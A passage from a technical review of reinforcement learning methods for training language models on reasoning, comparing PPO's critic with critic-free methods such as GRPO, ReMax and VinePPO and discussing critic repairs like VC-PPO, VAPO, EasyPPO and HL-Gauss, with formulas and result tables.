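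Papers on these methods reported gains over the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that software bugs had weakened many of the comparison runs. One bug, in the DeepSpeed training library, discarded all but the first part of each batch's gradient. Another gave tokens the wrong weights when batches contained responses of different lengths. Fixing both raised supervised fine-tuning's average score on six tests, without reinforcement learning, from 48.3 to 54.0. The mixed-method runs used other training software, so the first bug affected only the comparison runs.

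With the bugs fixed, the team compared the methods on the same 46,000 mathematics problems and expert solutions. The first four rows below show the team's own runs, and the last three show published scores. "Other subjects" is the average score on three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Training | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Other subjects, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B |
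|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning clearly performs better in mathematics, even against LUFFY's published average of 50.1. Extra compute does not explain the lead, since a version with only 50 steps of reinforcement learning averaged 55.6 using about 55% of LUFFY's training compute. On Llama, reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning began with a training reward of about 60%, while LUFFY and ReLIFT never exceeded 30%. The policy seems to learn more from reinforcement once it can already solve many of the problems.

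SRFT scored higher in other subjects, so mixing the losses may preserve more general ability. The mixed methods also started from base models, and Limozin and colleagues point out that one of them might still help after proper supervised fine-tuning. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025) comes closer to testing this because it mixes expert data into the training of an instruction-tuned model, but the comparison did not include its method.

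### Forgetting without an extra loss

Recent studies suggest that on-policy training already preserves earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found this across several tasks, model families and sizes. It attributed the difference mainly to training on the policy's own responses, rather than to the KL penalty or the method of estimating advantages.

*RL's Razor* (2025) tested this on science questions with four objectives. GRPO and a version of REINFORCE that learns only from correct responses used the policy's own samples, while supervised fine-tuning and a preference method used fixed data. At the same accuracy on the new task, the on-policy methods stayed closer to the original model and forgot less, whether or not they learned from wrong answers. VAPO's imitation loss closely resembles that version of REINFORCE, so it should cause less forgetting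 than a loss on expert solutions.

Supervised training on expert answers can cause forgetting even when the answers are correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple model with one-token answers that this training also teaches the model to copy the demonstrator's choice among equally good answers, which can disturb what the model learned before. The reinforcement learning objective doesn't favor one correct answer over another.

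Given these results, the model's own text might work better than pretraining text in a protective loss. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a similar idea outside reinforcement learning. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a series of tasks lowered its scores on earlier ones by 13.9 points on average. Mixing in the model's own earlier responses, at 10% of the data, reduced the drop to 0.65 points. At 1%, the drop was 2.3 points, 46% smaller than with stored training examples. However, low-scoring responses protected the model less well than the stored examples.

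None of these studies compares PPO with and without a pretraining loss. InstructGPT's results show that training on a model's own responses does not always prevent forgetting, since its plain PPO model did worse than the SFT model in reading comprehension and translation. *RL's Razor* predicts forgetting from how far a model moves from its base model on the new task, but InstructGPT's regressions persisted even when a very strong KL penalty pulled the policy toward GPT-3 on that task.

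## Replacing the critic with averages over sampled responses

Adding a pretraining loss increases the computation needed for each PPO update, but removing the critic greatly reduces it because there is no second large network to train. According to Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, open-source developers largely stopped using critics after DeepSeek-R1 reached strong reasoning performance without one.

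### The critic's two jobs

A critic reduces noise in the update and assigns credit to individual tokens. To see how much noise it can remove, suppose a correct response earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$. Subtracting the prompt's average reward leaves an average squared advantage of $p(1-p)$. An exact critic, which knows the chance of success $V(s_t)$ from each partial response, leaves only

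$$p(1-p) - \text{Var}\left(V(s_t)\right).$$

Suppose a correct response gets a reward of 1, an incorrect one gets 0, and the policy solves a prompt half the time. The variance of the reward around the prompt's average is then 0.25. If, at some point in the response, half of the partial responses have a 90% chance of success and the other half have a 10% chance, the variance around an exact critic's predictions at that point is only 0.09.

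With an exact critic and λ = 0, each token's advantage is the change it made in the chance of success, so a token that changed nothing gets zero. A group average is one number per prompt, so every token in a response gets the same advantage. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025), which applies GRPO to classic control tasks, likewise notes that the group average reduces variance but cannot assign credit within an episode. The update still points in the right direction on average because undeserved credit cancels over many samples, but training without a critic may need more samples.

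Reducing noise and assigning credit also require different degrees of accuracy. A critic that only separates hard prompts from easy ones already removes a lot of noise. To assign credit, it must estimate how one step changes the odds of success, and that change is usually much smaller than the difference between hard and easy prompts.

### Three substitutes

ReMax, from Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ReMax*, has the policy write one extra response to each prompt by always choosing its most likely token. The reward of this greedy response, $\bar{y}$, is the baseline in the gradient

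$$\left(R(x,y) - R(x,\bar{y})\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Like RLOO's baseline, the greedy response's reward adds no bias when used as a baseline, but it can be a crude estimate of the average reward. If rewards are 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, a wrong greedy response makes the baseline 0, which is the same as having no baseline.

For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the critic and everything needed to train it took 46% of PPO's GPU memory, while the reward model took 4%. ReMax used about 46% less GPU memory than PPO and ran about 1.6 times as fast, partly because the freed memory allowed larger batches. Li and colleagues report that ReMax matched or beat PPO's results, and suggest this may be because it has fewer settings to tune.

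*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which samples $G$ responses to each prompt and uses

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

as the advantage of every token in response $i$. DeepSeek later trained its general-purpose model V3 in the same way, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains. GRPO trains on every response it generates, so it wastes none on the baseline. Its hidden cost is variety: a batch of 256 responses covers 256 prompts in PPO but only 16 in GRPO with groups of 16.

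VinePPO, which Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps PPO's credit assignment and replaces only the critic's predictions. A program can return to any point in a response by feeding the partial text back to the policy. VinePPO does this at the start of each reasoning step, samples $K$ fresh continuations, and takes their average reward as the value of that point:

$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R\left(x, y^{(k)}\right), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t).$$

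The second formula applies to steps before the last, where the observed reward replaces $\hat{V}(s_{t+1})$.

These estimates are unbiased, but they are noisy and require a lot of computation. With nine continuations and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 0.17. For a solution of eight equal steps, sampling nine continuations from the start of each step generates about as much text as 40 full responses.

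| Method | Source of the baseline | Extra text generated | Second network to train | Credit within a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic's prediction for each partial response | None | Yes | Per token, if the critic is accurate |
| ReMax | Reward of the greedy response | One response per prompt | No | None |
| GRPO | Mean reward of the group | None, but each prompt needs several responses | No | None |
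| VinePPO | Mean reward of fresh continuations | K continuations per step | No | Per step |

### Four responses, one of them correct

Suppose the policy generates four responses to a prompt, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The leave-one-out mean, which RLOO uses, is 0 for the correct response and 1/3 for each wrong one. The last two rows show what ReMax would assign to the same responses.

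| Method | Correct response | Each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean, no division | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Leave-one-out mean | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| ReMax, greedy response wrong | 1.00 | 0 |
| ReMax, greedy response right | 0 | −1.00 |

GRPO and the leave-one-out mean both give the correct response three times the weight of a wrong one. For this prompt alone, their updates point in the same direction and differ only in size.

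Neither method identifies which step made a response wrong. Suppose a wrong response had three steps: a good setup that raised the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.60, a correct calculation that raised it to 0.90, and a slip that led to a wrong answer. With exact values, VinePPO would give the steps advantages of +0.35, +0.30 and −0.90. These add up to −0.25, which is the advantage every token would get from subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO would therefore discourage the two good steps along with the bad one, and only other responses with the same setup and a better ending would correct this.

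### Groups with identical rewards

When all the responses sampled for a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage under GRPO or a leave-one-out mean is zero. If the policy solves a prompt 1% of the time, this happens in 96% of groups of four responses and 85% of groups of sixteen. At a 10% success rate, the figures are 66% and 19%.

Groups whose responses all receive the same reward contribute zero gradient. They do not bias the leave-one-out gradient, because those zeros belong in the average, but they shrink the effective batch and still take compute to generate. DAPO discards these groups and samples more prompts to replace them, which keeps the batch size steady but requires more generation. As the policy improves, it solves more prompts on every attempt, so the uniform groups shift from hard prompts to easy ones.

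PPO can still learn from a prompt where every attempt fails. If an attempt was on course until its last step, a good critic predicts a high reward up to that point, so PPO mainly penalizes the last step. A critic whose predictions don't reflect partial progress only adds noise here.

### How well PPO's critic ranks steps

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether PPO's critic can detect such progress. They trained two models, with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, on the GSM8K and MATH problems and compared the critic's predictions with success rates measured from many continuations. The critic's estimates were often poor, and it was barely better than chance at picking the best of several possible next steps.

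VinePPO changed only these estimates and beat PPO on both sets of problems. It matched PPO's best accuracy with up to nine times fewer gradient steps and up to three times less wall-clock time, even though the extra sampling made each step slower.

VinePPO's gains from better values for partial responses seem to conflict with the view of Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere that partial responses need no modeling. However, Ahmadian and colleagues limit their claim to training on human preferences, where their short responses had few distinct steps to tell apart. The VinePPO measurements also fit their λ experiment, in which the reward fell as PPO relied more on its critic. Together, the two studies suggest that inaccurate token-level credit is worse than none and that accurate credit helps in multi-step reasoning.

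### PPO and GRPO at equal compute

Most comparisons of PPO with critic-free methods use a single batch size. Wei and colleagues varied the batch size across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO used the same policy objective, which drops tokens whose probability ratio is outside the range 0.5 to 5. They differed in how they computed advantages and how many responses they sampled per prompt.

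The team also varied how much PPO relied on its critic by setting λ according to response length. For the first token of a long response, the observed reward had a weight of almost zero in the version that relied on the critic most, 14% in the middle version, and 51% in the version that relied on it least.

One set of runs trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems for 800 updates. Another trained Qwen3.5-4B for 200 updates on computer terminal tasks of up to 64 turns each. Batch sizes are numbers of responses or whole attempts at a task.

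| Task | Smaller batches | Larger batches |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Best PPO version ahead by 1.9 to 2.7 points at 4 and 16 | At 1,024 and 4,096, GRPO ahead of the most critic-reliant PPO and level with or ahead of the others |
| Terminal tasks | Both PPO versions ahead at 128 and 512, by up to 5.9 points | All three methods within 0.6 points at 2,048 |

Uniform groups probably explain part of PPO's lead in the smallest mathematics runs. At a batch size of 4, PPO trained on four different problems, while GRPO trained on two problems with two responses each. When the policy solves a problem half the time, both responses get the same reward in half of these pairs, and those pairs provide no learning signal.

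Wei and colleagues give a more general explanation. They describe each method by its alignment $c$, the cosine between its average gradient and the true one, and its noise scale $\nu$, the variance of its gradient relative to the squared length of the average. With batch size $B$, the expected cosine between one batch's gradient and the true gradient is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

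Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 500$, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 2{,}000$. At a batch size of 100, PPO's cosine is 0.33 and GRPO's is 0.22. The two are equal at a batch size near 2,200, and at 10,000 PPO's is 0.78 and GRPO's is 0.91, because a larger batch removes noise but not the critic's bias.

The team measured these quantities only in simulated control tasks. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 for episodes of 5 actions to 4,032 for episodes of 200. PPO's average gradient was always less well aligned than GRPO's, and its noise scale was lower in only 66 of 90 comparisons, so a critic does not reliably reduce noise. In the same control tasks, PPO at λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 of the version that relied on the critic least. Most of the benefit in these tasks seems to come from a baseline that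 changes during the episode, and little from replacing observed rewards with predictions.

Taking compute into account changes the ranking of PPO and GRPO at large batch sizes. On the terminal tasks, the middle version of PPO with a batch size of 128 matched GRPO with 512 and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048, GRPO matched both PPO versions with 18% to 29% less compute. In mathematics, GRPO at 1,024 had the highest average score and used less compute than any run with a larger batch.

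Several choices favored PPO. Its critic received information hidden from the policy, such as the reference solution or the tests for a terminal task. On the terminal tasks, the critic also trained on 16,000 attempts before the policy started to change, equal to 62.5% of the 25,600 attempts in a whole run at a batch size of 128. The team tuned the critic's learning rate but used one learning rate for the policy throughout. Each terminal configuration had a single training seed, so its error bars cover only variation between repeated evaluations.

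PPO and critic-free methods perform about equally in smaller comparisons on single-turn tasks. *AgentArk* (2026) trained a model with PPO and with GRPO on the same rewards for intermediate reasoning steps. PPO was ahead in six of eight results, by an average of 0.5 points on GSM8K and 0.1 on medical questions. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.567 with PPO and 0.575 with GRPO after 250 steps on the Countdown number puzzle. Critic-free methods have a clear lead at equal compute only in short chat responses, as in Spangher and colleagues' tests.

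### Agents that act over many turns

An agent writes a response, receives output from a tool or website, and writes again, often dozens of times before it earns a reward. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on WebShop, where the agent searches an online store for a product that fits a description, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto target squares. Its variant treats each turn as one action, so the critic makes one prediction per turn instead of one per token. The table shows average rewards.

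| Task | Model | GRPO | PPO, per token | PPO, per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, no long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, long reasoning | Collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | Collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

GRPO matched ordinary PPO where it stayed stable. To prevent the WebShop collapse, the team tried dropping the division by the standard deviation, removing the KL penalty, and sampling more prompts with fewer responses each. Only the last change helped, and it delayed the collapse rather than preventing it. On Sokoban, PPO and GRPO both made 16 attempts at each of 32 puzzles per batch, so more varied prompts cannot explain why PPO did not collapse.

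Li and colleagues conclude that GRPO has a fundamental limitation in multi-turn tasks. The terminal runs of Wei and colleagues are evidence against this, since GRPO trained with up to 64 turns per task and caught up with PPO at the largest batch size. The two studies used different tasks, models and rules for discarding tokens, any of which could determine whether a noisy run collapses or only learns slowly. *Turn-PPO* also gave both methods the same number of attempts, but PPO used more compute because of its critic.

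Another argument against GRPO concerns tasks that give a reward at every turn. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the group mean estimates only the value of the starting prompt, so an agent that received a large reward in its first turn would get a high advantage for everything it did afterwards, including its mistakes. The paper calls this a bias, and the advantage of a single turn is indeed biased. But Shen and colleagues show that rewards from before an action add noise to the update but do not bias it, like the earlier tokens' KL penalties in REINFORCE. Counting only the rewards that come after each action removes that noise without requiring a critic.

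Replacing a critic with more samples is also less efficient when tasks are long. ReMax relies on responses being quick to generate, but in Wei and colleagues' terminal runs, generation already took about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours. Each attempt also needed a sandbox, an isolated computer where the agent could run commands.

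## Repairing the critic for long responses

Dropping the critic is one way to deal with its poor predictions. Several teams have instead tried to train it better, mostly for long mathematical solutions. They changed how the critic is initialized, which targets it learns from, and which responses it is trained on.

### The critic's starting point in a chat model

Recipes for training chat models usually initialize the critic from the reward model. Zheng and colleagues doubted in 2023 that this was suitable, because a reward model scores finished responses and a critic has to evaluate every partial one. They tried two changes to PPO-max. One initialized the critic from the SFT model with a random output layer. The other trained only the critic until its loss was close to zero before updating the policy.

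Initializing the critic from the reward model or from the SFT model led to similar final results, and the runs differed only early in training. Pretraining the critic made training steadier, which the team attributes to better advantage estimates. They recommend this pretraining in place of the usual learning rate warmup.

Zheng and colleagues also compared values of λ. The advantages varied less at λ = 0 than at λ = 1, but training was numerically less stable. The team used 0.9 in all its other experiments because most earlier PPO work had. The comparison covered estimated values and advantages, so it does not show that 0.9 produces better responses.

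*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* proposes pretraining a value model directly from preference data. It argues that learning a critic during reinforcement learning is redundant, because this stage adds no reward information beyond the human comparisons already collected. One difficulty is that the value of a partial response depends on how the current policy would finish it, and the policy changes during training.

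### How a copied reward model shortens responses

In long reasoning, a critic that starts out badly can ruin the policy before it recovers. Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) describe this failure in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on a few dozen examples of the reasoning format, then ran PPO on past AIME problems and other hard mathematics. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, and they used no KL penalty.

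With the usual chat settings (a critic initialized from a reward model and λ = 0.95), accuracy fell as soon as training began and responses became much shorter. The checker scored only the final answer and did not reward short responses, so the team looked for the cause in the advantage estimates.

A reward model's scores are valid only at the end-of-text token, and it tends to score partial responses lower the less complete they are. When it is used as a critic, its predictions therefore start too low and rise as the response gets longer, even if the chance of success stays the same. GAE then credits each rise to the latest token. Yuan and colleagues plotted advantages by position and found that the earliest tokens had the largest upward bias.

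This can reward stopping early. Suppose a typical response has 1,000 tokens and an expected reward of 0 throughout, but the critic's prediction climbs evenly from −1 to 0. At λ = 0.95, each token far from the end gets an advantage of about 0.02, even though it doesn't change the expected reward. Now suppose the policy sometimes stops after 100 tokens, where the critic predicts −0.9, and these short answers have an expected reward of −0.4. Stopping ends the response, so its advantage is the actual reward minus the prediction, or 0.5 on average. PPO then reinforces stopping 25 times as strongly as continuing, although stopping lowers the expected reward from 0 to −0.4.

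At λ = 1, continuing would have an average advantage of 0.9 and stopping 0.5, which is the right order. In this example, the collapse requires both a critic whose predictions climb and an actor λ that relies on them. (The "actor" is another name for the policy, and its λ is the one used for the advantages.)

### The reward's weight in the critic's targets

A low λ also makes it harder for the critic to correct itself. If the only reward $R$ comes at the last token $T$, the critic's target is

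$$\hat{R}_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1}V(s_{t+l}) + \lambda^{T-t}R.$$

At λ = 0.95, the reward has a weight of about 0.08 in the critic's target for a token 50 positions before the end, and about 5 × 10⁻²³ for a token 1,000 positions before the end. The rest of the target consists of the critic's own predictions for later positions, which are 20 tokens ahead on average. If the critic fitted every target exactly but did not generalize between positions, the reward's influence would spread back about 20 tokens per batch and take about 50 batches to reach the start of a 1,000-token response. This estimate is pessimistic because real critics do generalize between positions.

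At λ = 1, the target at every token is simply $R$, which is noisier but free of the critic's old errors.

Yuan and colleagues propose two remedies, which they call value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). First, they pretrain the critic at λ = 1 on responses from the fixed SFT policy. Second, during reinforcement learning, they keep λ at 1 for the critic's targets but use a lower value, such as 0.95, for the advantages, because they argue that regression tolerates noise better than a policy gradient does. During pretraining, the critic's loss fell quickly and then slowly. They interpret the fast phase as learning the range of rewards and the slow phase as learning which tokens help.

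They also argue that the actor can use a critic trained at a different λ without adding bias. Their proof shows that the prediction subtracted at the current token cancels on average. But when the actor's λ is below 1, the advantage also includes predictions for later tokens, and errors in those do not cancel.

### What the VC-PPO ablation measures

The ablation used a context limit of 8,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME with one attempt per problem.

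| Critic | Same λ for actor and critic | Separate λ values |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the reward model | 5.6% | – |
| Pretrained | 29.4% | 41.9% |

Yuan and colleagues write that removing pretraining also caused a notable drop, but their table has no score for separate λ values without pretraining.

The score of 29.4% is ambiguous too. In another experiment, the team kept the critic's λ at 1 and varied the actor's.

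| Actor's λ | AIME | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 | 48.1 | 11.7 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 29.4 | 46.9 | 8.4 |

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The last row has the same AIME and GPQA scores as the ablation run without separate λ values, although the Codeforces scores differ (8.4 and 9.9). Both rows probably describe a run with λ = 1 for both the actor and the critic. If so, the rise from 29.4% to 41.9% comes from lowering the actor's λ, and the ablation does not test whether a low λ harms the critic's targets.

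The best amount of pretraining is also uncertain. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, critics pretrained for 50, 100 and 150 steps led to AIME scores of 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1%. The team suggests that the longest pretraining caused overfitting. But increasing pretraining from 100 to 150 steps left the GPQA score almost unchanged and slightly raised the Codeforces score, so the drop on AIME may be noise.

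VC-PPO scored 41.9% on AIME to GRPO's 35.8% at the 8,000-token limit, and 48.8% to 38.9% at 16,000. With 32 attempts per problem at the longer limit, VC-PPO solved 73.3% and GRPO 70.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30. VC-PPO therefore seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. GPQA and Codeforces scores differed by less than a point. VC-PPO also used more compute because of its critic.

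### Credit that depends on the order

Together, the two remedies raised AIME accuracy by 36.3 points. If pretraining is added first, it accounts for 23.8 of those points and the separate λ values for the other 12.5. The split for the reverse order can't be calculated because the score for separate λ values without pretraining is missing. The nearest published figure comes from *VAPO*, which combines both remedies with five other changes and scored 11 on AIME 2024 without critic pretraining.

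| Order | Credit for pretraining | Credit for separate λ values |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining first | 23.8 | 12.5 |
| Separate λ first, if the missing score is 11 | 30.9 | 5.4 |
| Separate λ first, if the missing score is 5.6 | 36.3 | 0 |

The order in which the two changes are added matters unless the missing score, for separate λ values without pretraining, is 18.1. The VAPO figure suggests it is lower, because VAPO without pretraining still benefited from the other five changes. If so, separate λ values help a badly initialized critic only a little and a pretrained one much more. Pretraining accounts for most of the gain in either order.

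### A λ that grows with length

A fixed actor λ relies on the critic to different degrees in short and long responses. VAPO sets it by the response's length $l$:

$$\lambda_{\text{actor}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05.$$

This gives 0.95 for a response of 400 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.9975 for 8,000. The GAE weights then sum to about 5% of the response's length. *VAPO* motivates the rule by the near-zero weight of the reward in long responses, but the rule does not remove that problem for early tokens. At any substantial length, the final reward's weight in the first token's advantage is about $e^{-20}$, or 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the advantages of early tokens still depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions. The rule's effect is at the end of the response, where the number of tokens that the reward directly influences grows in proportion to the response's length.

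The team removed each of its seven changes from the full recipe in turn, using Qwen2.5-32B.

| Version | AIME 2024 | Drop from full VAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 | – |
| Without critic pretraining | 11 | 49 |
| Without separate λ values | 33 | 27 |
| Without length-dependent λ | 45 | 15 |
| Without the higher upper clipping limit | 46 | 14 |
| Without equal weight for every token | 53 | 7 |
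| Without the imitation loss | 54 | 6 |
| Without several responses per prompt | 55 | 5 |
| Plain PPO | 5 | 55 |

The seven drops add up to 123 points, more than twice the 55 points that separate VAPO from plain PPO. The changes therefore depend on one another, and their drops aren't shares of the total gain. Without critic pretraining, for example, the run collapsed much as plain PPO did, so the other six changes helped little.

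This table is better evidence for separate λ values than the earlier ablation. The team reports that the reward signal decayed before it reached early tokens in the run without them, so that run probably did use a critic λ below 1. VAPO's lead over critic-free training depended on several of its parts. DAPO, which has no critic, scored 50 with the same base model, and removing either the length-dependent λ or the higher clipping limit dropped VAPO below that score.

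### Truncated responses and the critic

By 2026, critic pretraining and λ = 1 were common in baseline runs, but PPO still collapsed. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to responses cut off by the length limit. These responses usually earn a low reward, though their reasoning may be sound, so many recipes drop them from the policy's update. In PPO, it is easy to drop them from the critic's training too, which changes what the policy learns.

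Suppose 60% of the responses to a prompt finish, with an average reward of 0.5, and the truncated ones receive a reward of 0. A critic trained on all of them predicts 0.3. A finished response of average quality then has an advantage of +0.2, which pushes the policy toward finishing. A critic trained only on finished responses predicts 0.5, so the same response has an advantage of 0.

If the actor and critic both train only on finished responses, PPO maximizes the average reward among those responses. A policy that finishes 20% of the time with an average reward of 0.8 then scores higher than one that finishes 90% of the time with an average of 0.5. If truncated responses count as zero, the first policy's overall reward is 0.16 and the second's is 0.45.

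Let $C$ be the event that a response finishes, $V_C$ the average reward of finished responses, and $V$ the average of all responses. For an accurate critic trained on everything, and with a whole response treated as one action, the policy's average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R-V)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta \mid C\right] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] + (V_C - V)\,\nabla_\theta\log P(C).$$

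The last term raises the probability of finishing whenever finished responses receive higher rewards. It disappears if the critic also trains only on finished responses, because $V_C$ then replaces $V$.

The team tested this with Qwen3.5-9B on open-ended programming problems that give partial credit. When they removed truncated responses from both the actor's and the critic's training data, the reward of finished responses rose, but the share of truncated responses approached 100%. Without filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Filtering only the actor's data worked best, though the reward still dropped sharply near step 160. In mathematics, the same filtering improved results at first, but that run later collapsed too.

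### Prompts with noisy rewards

The remaining instability led Zhou and colleagues to look at how much each prompt contributes to the critic's gradient. For a critic with a linear output layer and internal features $h$, the average squared gradient of that layer at state $s$ is

$$\|h\|^2\left[\left(V(s)-\mathbb{E}[R\mid s]\right)^2 + \text{Var}(R\mid s)\right].$$

Only the first term shrinks as the critic improves, so prompts with highly variable rewards come to dominate the gradient, even if the critic already predicts their average reward correctly. A prompt whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3 contributes 100 times as much squared noise as one with a standard deviation of 0.03.

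*EasyPPO* therefore weights each prompt's squared error by

$$w(s) \propto \frac{1}{\max(\hat{\sigma}(s),\,\varepsilon)},$$

where $\hat{\sigma}(s)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group of responses to that prompt. The floor $\varepsilon$ keeps groups with identical rewards from getting unlimited weight. GRPO divides advantages by the same quantity, but in the critic's loss, a fixed positive weight leaves the best prediction for each state unchanged.

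However, the weights depend on the same responses that the critic learns from. Suppose a policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, with 16 responses per group and rewards of 0 or 1. With the paper's floor of 0.125 for such rewards, a group with no successes gets about twice the weight of a group with one. The weighted average reward is about 3% rather than 5%. The team acknowledges that the method can introduce bias. At λ = 1, this error in the critic makes the policy's update noisier but does not bias it.

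The last change splits each batch into four smaller ones for the critic's updates. When an extreme response triggers gradient clipping, only the update from its quarter of the batch shrinks. The split helped only in combination with the weights. Without the weights, performance dropped and then recovered when the critic used one large batch, but collapsed permanently when it used four smaller ones. With the weights, both versions were stable.

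The main comparison covered the programming problems, AIME 2024, and Search-R1, in which the model answers questions using a search tool. The table gives each method's best validation score. HL-Gauss PPO trains its critic by classification.

| Method | Programming | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, actor-only filtering | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
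| VAPO without its imitation loss | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

EasyPPO's relative gains over PPO are 14.89%, 2.28% and 9.47%. The AIME gain is less than half a problem out of 30, and each score comes from a single run, so the ranking is uncertain. The difference in stability is clearer, since EasyPPO was the only method that did not collapse on any task. In a further test on the programming problems with three runs per method, PPO with actor-only filtering collapsed twice and EasyPPO never did.

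VAPO scored below PPO on two of the three tasks, whereas the VAPO paper reported a 55-point lead over plain PPO. The PPO runs here used a pretrained critic and λ = 1, unlike the plain PPO in that paper. Most of VAPO's original lead may therefore be due to a weak baseline.

### Critics trained by classification

*Start Classifying* (2026) changes the critic's loss and leaves the policy's update alone. Instead of predicting a single number, the critic assigns a probability $p_i$ to each of 101 bins across the range of possible rewards, and its prediction is

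$$V(s) = \sum_i p_i\,z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the center of bin $i$. For a reward of 1, the training target spreads probability over the bins around 1 in a narrow bell curve. The method, HL-Gauss, comes from earlier work on regression and value learning.

The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged its scores over five mathematics competitions. All versions of PPO used critic pretraining. The two-bin version predicts only success or failure. The one-hot version puts all the target probability in one of 101 bins, and the two-hot version splits it between two neighboring bins.

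| Training | Average accuracy | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.62 | 40.74 |
| DAPO | 16.00 | 42.34 |
| PPO, squared error | 15.88 | 38.48 |
| PPO, two bins | 15.50 | 45.67 |
| PPO, one-hot | 14.86 | 43.55 |
| PPO, two-hot | 17.55 | 45.00 |
| PPO, HL-Gauss | 18.74 | 48.06 |

HL-Gauss beats squared-error PPO by 2.9 points in average accuracy and by 9.6 points with 256 attempts. It also raised the average on Search-R1 from 44.9 to 47.1. But the controls suggest that single runs vary a lot. At λ = 1 every target is 0 or 1, so the two-bin, one-hot and two-hot critics all learn essentially the same two-way classification. Their average accuracies still differ by up to 2.7 points, nearly as much as HL-Gauss's 2.9-point lead. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, HL-Gauss beat PPO on Search-R1 but not on the other two tasks.

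HL-Gauss improved the critic's predictions. *Start Classifying* estimated the true chance of success from 256 continuations of each partial solution. HL-Gauss reduced the Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, by 19%. The improvement was largest for partial solutions that would probably fail, where the squared-error critic overestimated the chance of success.

On AIME 2024, the critic's optimism gave wrong answers an average advantage of −0.60 and correct ones +0.23. With HL-Gauss, both averages were close to 0.46 in magnitude. On problems that the policy usually solves, even an exact critic gives wrong answers advantages of greater magnitude than correct ones, so the lower Brier score is stronger evidence of a better critic than the balanced advantages are.

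### Flat predictions

Using λ = 1 for the critic has a drawback that the 2025 repairs did not address. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that the true chance of success often changed sharply within a response while the critic's predictions barely changed. They estimated the true chance by sampling 128 to 256 continuations at each of 19 points in a response.

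At λ = 1, every token in a response has the same target $R$. If $\bar{V}$ is the critic's average prediction over the response, its loss is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\left(V(s_t)-R\right)^2 = \left(\bar{V}-R\right)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t\left(V(s_t)-\bar{V}\right)^2.$$

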